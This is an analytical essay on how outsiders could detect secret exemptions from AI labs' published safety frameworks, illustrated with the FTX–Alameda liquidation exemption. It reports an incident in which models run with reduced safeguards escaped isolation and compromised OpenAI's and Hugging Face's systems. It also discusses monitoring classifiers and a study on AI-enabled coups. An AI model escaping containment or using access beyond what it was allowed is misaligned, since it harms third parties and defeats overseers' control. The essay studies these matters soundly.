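# Detecting undisclosed privileged exemptions in AI lab safety commitments

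## Safety frameworks and the duty to follow them

A safety framework (or frontier safety framework) is a public document in which an AI developer states which dangers it tests its models for and which protections and approvals the results require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed the idea. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Customers, governments and the public mostly cannot see what happens inside a lab, so they treat these documents as an account of it.

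In an undisclosed privileged exemption, the people who control a rule abuse that trust by secretly releasing a favoured person, customer, model or project from it, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did for its sister trading firm, Alameda Research. Judging whether an outsider could catch an AI lab doing this requires knowing what the rules are, who applies them, and who has a legal right to check.

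### One rule from test to release

OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is the easiest to follow from start to finish because a model triggered it in 2026. The rule is part of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

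On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days. In separate expert-led tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system to full control of the machine.

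OpenAI's published rule requires it to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Before release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it paused some frontier training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and held back larger runs for longer; it restarted the biggest on August 28. It trained Astra to refuse more (91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol), added monitoring that can stop a task midway, and restricted the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

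The rule requires a "halt" and the pause was partial, but this is not necessarily a breach. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in the same post in which it judged the safeguards sufficient, so on paper the model was never Critical without sufficient safeguards. But the finding that a model is Critical triggers the rule, and OpenAI decides when to make that finding. An outsider cannot tell from the two dates how long people inside OpenAI had already thought Astra was Critical.

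OpenAI also handles approval internally. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's release-day *Safety overview* (2026) names who signed off or reports what the advisory group recommended. Readers see the outcome but not the internal record of the decision, where an exemption would show up.

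Some critics think OpenAI's framework hardly contains a rule to be exempt from. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) defend the claim in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The approval step gives them some support, because the framework openly allows leadership to overrule the advisory group. Granting that discretion may be a bad idea, but it differs from a secret exemption because anyone can read about it. If anything, a lab with this much written discretion has less need of secret exemptions, because it can reach many of the same results openly.

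### Safeguards, and the many copies of a model

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model does or who can use it. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training it to refuse. Others are separate, such as classifiers, which are programs that check what users send or what the model sends back, and block or flag anything dangerous. In plans from 2024, Anthropic (2026) described classifiers that score an answer while the model is still writing it, backed by a slower layer in which a small, cheap model screens traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. OpenAI now also uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), these sample every token (a word or piece of a word), aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and add roughly 20% to the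 computing cost.

A lab can turn off an external safeguard for one account and leave it on for everyone else, without changing the model. Labs do this openly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for exempting trusted users from its classifiers, and the 2024 plans describe vetting such partners for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their work. OpenAI reserves Astra's advanced cyber abilities for testers and members of the Daybreak Blue programme. Readers therefore know that a privileged group exists, but they don't know who is in it.

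"The model" can also refer to several versions. During training, a developer saves copies at intervals, called checkpoints, and any of them can be run. (OpenAI lists encryption of checkpoints among its protections for Astra.) Labs also use helpful-only models, which are trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, mainly to test internally what a model can do without refusals. So a lab may have legitimate reasons to hold a guarded product and several unguarded versions of it at the same time.

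Internal deployment means a lab uses a model itself, before or without releasing it publicly. The most instructive case so far is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running models with reduced safeguards to test their full cyber abilities. The models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

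Labs normally test models with safeguards lowered, and a lab that never did so would know less about its own models. Finding an unguarded model inside a lab is therefore weak evidence of a hidden exemption. Anyone trying to detect one would also need to know whether the published rules allow that use and who approved it.

The published rules cover internal use less thoroughly than release. At the High cyber threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal deployment. This requirement does not cover small-scale use. Anthropic's periodic public Risk Reports cover an internal model only if it does large-scale, fully autonomous research or Anthropic determines that it could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of models already covered. Since the breach, OpenAI has added an alignment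 evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### The versions in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page last updated on December 2. It is the fifth version since February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

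One of those recommendations directly concerns privileged insiders. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer will probably need controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. This is about as close as a framework comes to addressing privileged exemptions explicitly, but it is a recommendation for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold includes central logs of all critical development activity, which AI would search for concerning behaviour by insiders, among other things.

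The firmer commitments concern the Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each one. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

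Anthropic's policy commits it either to keep its practices in line with the protections described in a Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Anthropic can therefore depart from a described safeguard, disclose this months later, and still comply with the policy. It also decides which departures are noteworthy. A hidden exemption under this clause would be a noteworthy departure that somebody kept out of the next report. Until that report appears, outsiders cannot distinguish a hidden exemption from a departure that Anthropic intends to disclose.

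OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still version 2, dated April 15, 2025, as far as the public record shows. The company announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the document because, in Constantin's account, it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. No successor seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and the latest revision appears to be 3.1, from April 2026.

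### From promise to legal duty

For their first two years, companies' safety frameworks were voluntary promises. A lab that ignored its own framework risked its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under general laws against misleading statements. Legislators then built on these frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of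 material they removed and keep the full version for five years. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab that secretly excused a customer from a binding rule could therefore violate the act twice, by breaking the rule and by assuring the public that it follows its rules. The act's weak point is discovering such violations, because it does not require an outside audit or give any agency a routine right to inspect a lab's records. California's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use, but the developer writes both.

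The EU gives its regulator more information and power. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. They must write a framework, implement it, and give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may get only a summary. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the binding duties. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and ask for access, including to source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

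The duties in New York's RAISE Act do not begin until January 1, 2027. Under the terms announced when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All of these laws also affect employees who report violations, which a later section covers.

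The law mostly does not bind labs to their best-known safety documents. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU code. The Frontier Governance Framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. However, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment, and no court seems to have decided whether that reference makes the approval procedure legally binding. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. Someone who found a secret exemption would therefore have to establish which document contained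 the rule before calling the exemption illegal.

The legal document is also vaguer. In it, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations and says it "may" seek outside experts' views. It is hard to prove that anyone was excused from a duty to do what is appropriate. OpenAI also allows itself 30 days to publish a material update, as California law permits, so a rule could be looser for up to 30 days before readers learned of the change. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to publish a new version of its voluntary policy no later than the day it takes effect.

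The labs mostly do the day-to-day compliance checks themselves. OpenAI relies on internal legal and compliance reviews and on a yearly assessment of the framework. If it finds that it has not adhered to the EU code, it promises a plan to correct the lapse but does not promise to disclose it publicly. Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company kept its main procedural commitments but does not assess whether the results were safe.

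Self-checking does find lapses. In 2024, after its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and nobody had much reason to hide them.

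## What counts as an undisclosed privileged exemption

Anthropic's late evaluations broke a rule without favouring anyone. A hidden exemption is something more specific. It exists when five conditions hold together:

1. A lab has published a rule and stated it as general.
2. The lab does not apply the rule to some person, customer, model or project that the wording covers.
3. The people who control the rule granted that release.
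4. They conceal it from people who rely on the rule.
5. The release matters enough that knowing about it would change those people's judgement.

The rule has to be public because outsiders can't rely on a rule they have never seen. If a lab has a private habit of testing every model twice and once skips the second test, it doesn't mislead anyone outside the lab. The rule also has to be general. If a lab claims to screen only "most" traffic, leaving one customer unscreened doesn't contradict that claim.

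Patchy enforcement is a privileged exemption only if it favours a particular party. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, because the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. That gap in coverage favoured no one. A favoured party can be a friend or an investor, but it can also be a model with a launch date.

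A privileged exemption is granted by people who could have enforced the rule and chose not to. An employee who copies an unguarded checkpoint and runs it at home has evaded the lab's rules, because nobody with that authority allowed it. The people who grant an exemption may never write it down. An executive who learns that one customer's traffic bypasses the classifiers, and leaves it that way, has in effect granted one. Unwritten grants are hard to prove, since a technical record can show the bypass without showing who knew about it.

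An exemption can be known to a lab's board and still be concealed from the public. Concealment doesn't require a lie. If a lab keeps a general rule on its website, not mentioning an exception is enough to mislead people. FTX misled its customers this way when it didn't disclose that Alameda was exempt from its automatic liquidation rules.

An exemption's effect must be large enough to matter, or the definition would cover a one-day extension on a form. This is the vaguest condition, but a standard Anthropic wrote for another purpose can be used to judge it. Anthropic treats a public Risk Report as "significantly redacted" if it omits information "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in evaluating the overall risk, so that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the company. An exemption's effect is likewise large enough if leaving the exemption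 out would have that result. The number of people involved is a poor guide, since one account with an unguarded model that could help build a biological weapon matters more than a thousand accounts with a relaxed profanity filter.

An exemption counts regardless of the lab's motive, because the people relying on the rule are just as mistaken about what it covers even if the lab hid the exemption for reasons it sincerely thinks are good.

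### What it is easily confused with

Unlike a plain breach, an exemption requires someone to grant it. A team that finishes its evaluations late because it was slow has broken the rule, but if an executive told it to ignore the deadline for one favoured model, that is an exemption. The completion date in the records would be the same in both cases.

When a rule is ambiguous, it is unclear whether anyone needed an exemption from it. In the same 2024 review that reported the late evaluations, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in its policy with other tests. On one reading, Anthropic had to amend the policy before making that change. Anthropic thought the new tests were better and later removed the ambiguity.

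Whoever interprets a safety framework can use that role to favour particular projects. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final call when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on interpretation. If either interprets the framework leniently for one project but not for the next comparable one, the lenient interpretation was in effect an exemption. An outsider would need to see both decisions to notice.

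An amendment changes the rule for everyone from a stated date. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of its models. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard had to stop, and the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that those who could did not significantly affect the risk. Readers can look up both the change and the argument, though they may find the argument unconvincing.

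A narrow definition leaves an activity outside the rule from the start. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, complained that companies use technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular use). Both could criticise OpenAI because outsiders could see the gaps.

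A disclosed exception can be far larger than a hidden one. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is a big departure from ordinary safeguards. It trained the model to find zero-days and chain exploits together, with fewer refusals. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), the model completed 95% of the requests in an internal benchmark that covered exploit chains, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a system. OpenAI offers it only through Daybreak Red, the higher tier of its programme for vetted security professionals.

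### Six cases

Testers who use a helpful-only model have no undisclosed exemption if the published rules provide for that use. OpenAI's framework calls for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, if necessary a separate variant, because the tests should approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. There might be an undisclosed exemption if the testers kept the model afterwards for their own work, since the published reason covers only testing.

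Suppose the permission appears only in an internal manual, while the public framework promises safeguards on every use of the model. The lab has then concealed an exemption from a general rule. Whether the exemption matters depends on scale and containment, which outsiders can't see. Someone who knows how labs test would probably not worry about a dozen testers in a sealed environment. Several hundred testers, or an environment with a route to the internet, would be more concerning, particularly after the Hugging Face breach. A lab could avoid this problem by publishing a sentence that discloses the exemption.

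The clearest case is a lab that claims classifiers screen all traffic on its public product, while its chief executive has had an engineer exclude the chief executive's own account. This exemption could matter to the overall risk even though it covers only one person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize power with AI, ranks leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt this. It recommends security against unauthorised use of guardrail-free models that holds up even against senior executives. The study concerns much more advanced AI than existed when it was written, so its argument may not settle the matter for any particular model. More immediately, the exemption would prove that one person can have a rule waived, and anyone who learned this would trust the lab's other rules less.

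Whether a chief executive's access counts as an exemption also depends on the wording of the rule. OpenAI's framework ties its safeguards against misuse to external deployment, so a chief executive using a research copy inside the company might not break that rule. At Anthropic, a chief executive who had passed the same vetting as other trusted users would fit within the published exception to its classifiers, but one who had skipped it would have an exemption from the vetting requirement.

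In the fourth case, a board votes to release one model before the lab has finished the required tests. The minutes record the vote, but the lab does not publish it. This is still a hidden exemption despite the board's authority, because hidden exemptions by definition come from people with authority, and the public still believes that the lab completed the tests. It may be the easiest of these cases to prove later, because an auditor who reads the minutes would find the vote.

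The waiver would be a disclosed exception if the lab announced it with the release. Notice is timely if people receive it before they act on the belief that the lab followed the rule. A lab can also warn readers that notice may come late, as Anthropic does.

If a framework openly leaves internal use out of its definition of "deployment", an internal project is not exempt, because the rule never applied to it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes close to this. According to OpenAI, it covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. If a lab keeps its special definition in an internal document, however, the omission counts as an undisclosed exemption. Most people would think that a company whose whole staff uses a model has deployed it, and a lab that knows this and privately means something else is misleading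 them.

The last case is a framework rewritten the day before a release. If the lab publishes the new text that day, it has amended the framework, even if its motives were cynical. But if it loosens the rule on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the new text three weeks later, the public spends those weeks relying on a rule that no longer applies. OpenAI's 30-day allowance for publishing updates makes such a gap possible. The change is a hidden exemption if the lab made it to benefit one model, even if the wording is general. If it really applies to every model, it is a concealed amendment, which is bad for other reasons, though either may be legal.

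### OpenAI's "may adjust" clause

A real clause tests the definition better than any of these. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

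The framework lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area only after it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to validate that they are.

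If OpenAI followed all of this, the change would not be a hidden exemption, because it would apply to a whole capability area, under a power that OpenAI published in advance, and the public would know about it. Marcus and Tegmark object that the rule is too lenient, and they may be right, but a lab can apply a lenient rule honestly.

Whether an exemption counts as undisclosed therefore depends mostly on the acknowledgement. If OpenAI quietly lowered the safeguards for one important model and justified this internally by pointing to a competitor, that would be a hidden exemption, and OpenAI could not defend it by citing the clause. If OpenAI acknowledged the change but had not properly checked what the competitor was doing, it would be publicly breaking its own conditions.

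The framework does not specify whether the acknowledgement must come before the weaker safeguards take effect, how much detail it must contain, or who receives the validating information. A vague sentence buried in a long document might technically be enough. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has risen. The clause still helps anyone looking for exemptions, because if someone later proved that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards to match a rival, the lack of a public acknowledgement would be evidence of concealment.

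### Why disclosure matters more than equal treatment

The definition allows labs to treat people differently, because equal treatment would work badly. A request to find an exploitable flaw in a program can look the same whether it comes from a defender who will fix the flaw or an attacker who will use it. A lab with one setting for everybody must refuse both or help both. Testers also need an exception, because refusals would hide what the model could do if it were jailbroken or stolen.

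OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is a reasonable example of how to make an exception. OpenAI vets defenders, and those it approves get fewer classifier-based refusals when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or check that a patch works. Its safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. From June 1, 2026, OpenAI also required individual members who use its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic called vetting such partners a "compensating control", a check that makes up for one the lab has relaxed.

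Because OpenAI has published this arrangement, outsiders can take it into account. A bank worried about cyberattacks can ask how good the vetting is and what happens if a member's account is stolen. If the programme were secret, the bank would underestimate its risk and have no reason to ask. Publication also forces a lab to give reasons that it can defend to outsiders, and labs would have to drop some exemptions as a result. FTX, for example, would probably have lost its customers if it had announced Alameda's privileges.

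A disclosed exemption can still be a bad idea. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that GPT-5.6-Cyber came out three days after OpenAI delayed Astra over its cyber capability. The article says the Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. That is slightly too strong, because the framework accepts "trust-based access" as one possible argument that safeguards are sufficient. It gives identity checks and existing customer relationships as examples of ways to establish trust, but sets no criteria for access that an outsider could check.

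A category such as "trusted users" is a weak disclosure because it can cover anyone the lab likes. Readers need to know which safeguard the lab has relaxed, what replaces it, what someone must do to qualify, and roughly how many people have qualified. Without at least the qualifying criteria, they can't tell whether an exemption went to a vetted defender or to a friend of the lab's management.

Disclosure does not remove the danger of concentrated power that worries Forethought. A chief executive who openly had sole use of an extremely capable model might still be dangerous. Forethought therefore also recommends sharing capabilities among several independent parties.

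### When publication is itself a risk

Labs have a serious objection to publishing exemptions. A list of accounts with relaxed safeguards would show hackers whose passwords to steal, and details of which classifier is off for which kinds of request would help them decide what to do next. Some customers, such as government agencies, may also have legitimate reasons to keep their work secret.

This is a good argument against publishing names and technical settings, but a much weaker one against admitting that an exemption exists. Attackers learn little from knowing that some vetted defenders have a more permissive model, and OpenAI already advertises this. A lab can publish the category, the criteria and the approximate size of the group, and share the rest confidentially with a regulator or auditor.

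Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports is a useful model. Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. When it commissions a full external review, the reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any are material to their disagreements with Anthropic. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic does not otherwise restrict what they publish. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

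The same procedure could work for exemptions if the recipient of the disclosure is independent of both the people who granted the exemption and the people who benefit from it. The recipient would need to hear about the exemption early enough to object, and be free to announce that a material exemption exists without describing it. The lab would also have to state in the published rule that confidential exemptions are possible and name who reviews them. Otherwise the public would still believe the rule had no exceptions, even if a regulator had been told.

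Confidential notice mainly helps labs that want to be honest without being careless. Anthropic promises a full external review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, although the Trust can request a review at other times. The reviewers also start from what Anthropic has written, so if somebody leaves an exemption out of the unredacted report, there is no redaction to disclose and the reviewers have nothing to question.

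Governments complicate this because a government can be both the regulator and a favoured customer. Forethought warns that company leaders or officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems for security reasons, which are also the usual reasons for secrecy. If a security agency receives an exemption, notifying that agency does not provide independent oversight. The lab would have to inform a body outside the agency, such as a legislative committee with the necessary clearance.

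## How FTX exempted Alameda from its own rules

At FTX, the people who granted the exemption also owned the firm that benefited from it. Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded and ran the exchange, owned 90% of Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrency for its owners' profit. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, owned the other 10%. Outside investors held about a quarter of FTX's main company and none of Alameda, so any favour FTX did for Alameda put other people's money at risk for the benefit of Bankman-Fried and Wang.

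A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of seven fraud-related charges, and he received a 25-year sentence, according to The Block's *Auditor Prager Metis settles SEC charges for negligence while investigating FTX*. The verdict established the fraud but not every detail of how the exemption worked. Much of that detail comes from civil complaints by two US regulators, mainly the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Complaint* (2022) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)'s *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022). In February 2023 both regulators also sued Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, and those complaints, SEC (2023) and CFTC (2023), describe the code more precisely.

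### What automatic liquidation does

Suppose a customer deposits $10,000 at an exchange, borrows another $10,000 from other customers, and buys $20,000 of bitcoin. The customer's stake is the value of the bitcoin minus the $10,000 debt. Suppose the exchange requires this stake to stay above 10% of the bitcoin's value.

If the price falls 30%, the bitcoin is worth $14,000 and the stake is $4,000, or 29%, so the exchange does nothing. If the price falls 45%, the bitcoin is worth $11,000 and the stake is $1,000, or 9%. The exchange automatically sells the bitcoin, repays the lenders in full and leaves the customer with $1,000. But if the exchange doesn't sell and the price falls 60%, the bitcoin is worth $8,000. The customer can't repay the $10,000, and the lenders or the exchange must absorb the missing $2,000.

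Each customer therefore depends on the exchange applying this rule to everyone else. FTX promoted its version heavily. It told the CFTC that it recalculated each customer's position every 30 seconds and sold assets if the collateral was too low, until it was sufficient again. In December 2021 Bankman-Fried told a US House committee that FTX applied a "robust, consistent risk framework".

### Permission to go below zero

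In 2019, Singh created a setting called "allow negative" and a related function called "can withdraw below borrow". The setting let an account make trades without holding the assets to pay for them. The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried ordered the code for negative balances in about August 2019 and an update in about May 2020.

The setting seems to have started innocently. Singh first applied it to accounts that did no trading and only recorded money owed to FTX. The SEC accepts that he and Wang did not originally write the code to help Alameda take customers' assets. According to the CFTC, other executives later extended the setting to Alameda's trading accounts. The SEC first alleged that no other customer's account could go negative, but its complaint against Singh says a few others could, all controlled by Bankman-Fried.

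### Exemption from liquidation

Around May 2020, Bankman-Fried had FTX's engineers exempt Alameda from automatic liquidation. In August, Singh added code that sent an alert when Alameda's account was due for liquidation, instead of selling anything, to give Alameda time to move assets into the account. He told Wang, who replied that Alameda was unlikely ever to be liquidated. The CFTC says that FTX's code contained the exemption in several places, some of them redundant. Someone who found and deleted one could therefore have left Alameda exempt.

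The SEC (2022) alleges in a separate complaint against Wang and Caroline Ellison that Ellison, who became Alameda's co-chief executive in 2021, knew about the exemption and consented to it.

Liquidation might not have saved FTX's customers even if FTX had applied it to Alameda. Much of Alameda's collateral was FTT, a token that FTX had issued, and other tokens that few people traded. FTX valued these at their market price, although Alameda and FTX owned most of them and would have pushed the price down by selling. The SEC argues that a sale would not have raised enough to cover Alameda's debt. So besides exempting Alameda from the liquidation rule, FTX valued Alameda's collateral in a way that made the rule much less useful.

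### A credit line of about $65 billion

Alameda still had a borrowing limit, which could have contained the damage. Alameda reached this limit at least once. According to the CFTC, Bankman-Fried responded by telling Wang or other executives to raise it to a level that Alameda would be unlikely to exceed. After several increases, the limit was about $65 billion, more than four times the roughly $15 billion of assets that FTX claimed to hold on its platforms in 2021.

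Alameda could also withdraw what it borrowed and spend it elsewhere. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in May 2022 and outside lenders demanded their money back, Alameda repaid them with billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers.

Alameda also had smaller trading privileges. Its orders skipped parts of FTX's system and arrived several milliseconds before other customers' orders, which is an advantage in high-frequency trading. They also skipped the check that an account had enough assets for a trade. FTX later gave some other customers the faster connection.

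### The $8 billion account

Alameda owed a second debt, separate from its trading account. When FTX opened in May 2019, it had no bank accounts for customers' dollars, so it told customers to wire money to accounts that Alameda controlled. Some were in the name of North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary whose website, built by Singh, did not mention Alameda. Customers still saw their deposits on the screen while Alameda spent the money. FTX had its own bank accounts by about August 2020 but left the earlier deposits with Alameda.

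FTX recorded this debt under the name "fiat@ftx.com", which looks like an internal FTX account ("fiat" means ordinary government-issued money). In mid-2022 Singh's engineers calculated that Alameda's share of the debt was more than $8 billion, which was more than all the revenue FTX had ever earned. When they moved the debt to a different account in the database, FTX's software began charging Alameda interest, so Singh moved it again. The SEC says he did this on Bankman-Fried's instructions.

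The final account was technically one of Alameda's sub-accounts, but it did not have an Alameda email address, and its notes read "FTX fiat old". Bankman-Fried later called it "the weird Korean account". Anyone who added up only the accounts recognisable as Alameda's would have missed the $8 billion. But the account could still be identified by its settings, which allowed it to go negative and exempted it from liquidation.

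In a 2022 complaint, the CFTC alleged that Bankman-Fried wanted the move at least partly to reduce the risk of discovery. In its complaint against Singh, the CFTC says the request was at least partly meant to spare Alameda the interest. Both motives are possible, and the move made the debt harder to find regardless of the motive.

### What FTX told the public

FTX's terms of service promised customers that it would not lend out their digital assets or treat them as its own. The company also said it kept customers' assets separate from its own money.

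Bankman-Fried and Ellison publicly denied that Alameda had special privileges in the summer of 2022, around the time Singh was moving the $8 billion debt. In July, Bankman-Fried told the *Wall Street Journal* that "there are no parties that have privileged access." In August, Ellison said in a media appearance that FTX gave Alameda no "special treatment". The next month she told Bloomberg that Alameda didn't get "any different treatment from other market makers". By then Alameda had been exempt from liquidation for more than two years.

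These denials make FTX an unusually clear case of a hidden exemption. If FTX had said nothing, it would still have misled customers, but it would have been easier to dispute what they should have understood.

### The market-maker defence

Bankman-Fried defended the privileges as part of Alameda's role as a market maker, a firm that is always ready to buy and sell so that other customers can trade. The argument has some merit. Alameda was FTX's main market maker from the start, and the CFTC acknowledges that Singh knew of "business justifications" for at least some of Alameda's access to customers' assets.

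For example, Alameda could sell a rarely traded coin to a customer before it had the coin, which FTX called a "long tail" sale. An account that made such sales would need to go below zero. Alameda also exchanged stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) on FTX's behalf. An exchange might also reasonably worry that suddenly selling off its main market maker's holdings would hurt other traders.

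But these reasons support much narrower privileges than Alameda had. A market maker may need to be short of a particular coin for a while, but it doesn't need a $65 billion credit line or permission to withdraw customers' money to repay its own lenders.

A business reason also doesn't explain the secrecy. Someone lending money through FTX would want to know whether the biggest borrower could be liquidated, however good the reason for exempting it. If the reason was good, FTX could have published it along with the limits on Alameda's borrowing, and let customers decide whether to accept the risk. Ellison's statement to Bloomberg is especially hard to reconcile with the defence, because she denied that FTX treated Alameda differently from other market makers.

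The origin of "allow negative" suggests that executives can later use an exception that an engineer wrote for an ordinary purpose to do something much worse, without anyone writing new code. Somebody who approved the exception in 2019 and never looked at it again would not have known what it permitted in 2022.

### How it stayed hidden

In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022), John Ray, a restructuring specialist who took over as FTX's chief executive when it went bankrupt, gave a first account of what had happened. He believed that many employees, including some senior executives, had not known about the shortfall. He also found few lasting records of how FTX made decisions. Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted messages automatically, and encouraged employees to do the same.

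Alameda gave its lenders balance sheets that combined its debt to FTX with its loans from other companies and did not name FTX as a lender. After Alameda drew billions more from its credit line in 2022, Bankman-Fried told Ellison to hide that debt as well, according to the SEC.

Some of FTX's liquidation figures were also unreliable for outsiders looking for signs of trouble, because FTX had altered them. Alameda was a leading participant in a programme in which selected firms took over struggling customers' positions. In May 2022, Singh changed the recorded prices of some past liquidations that Alameda had handled through this programme. The CFTC says one goal was to make the insurance fund's losses look smaller.

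### What the auditors missed

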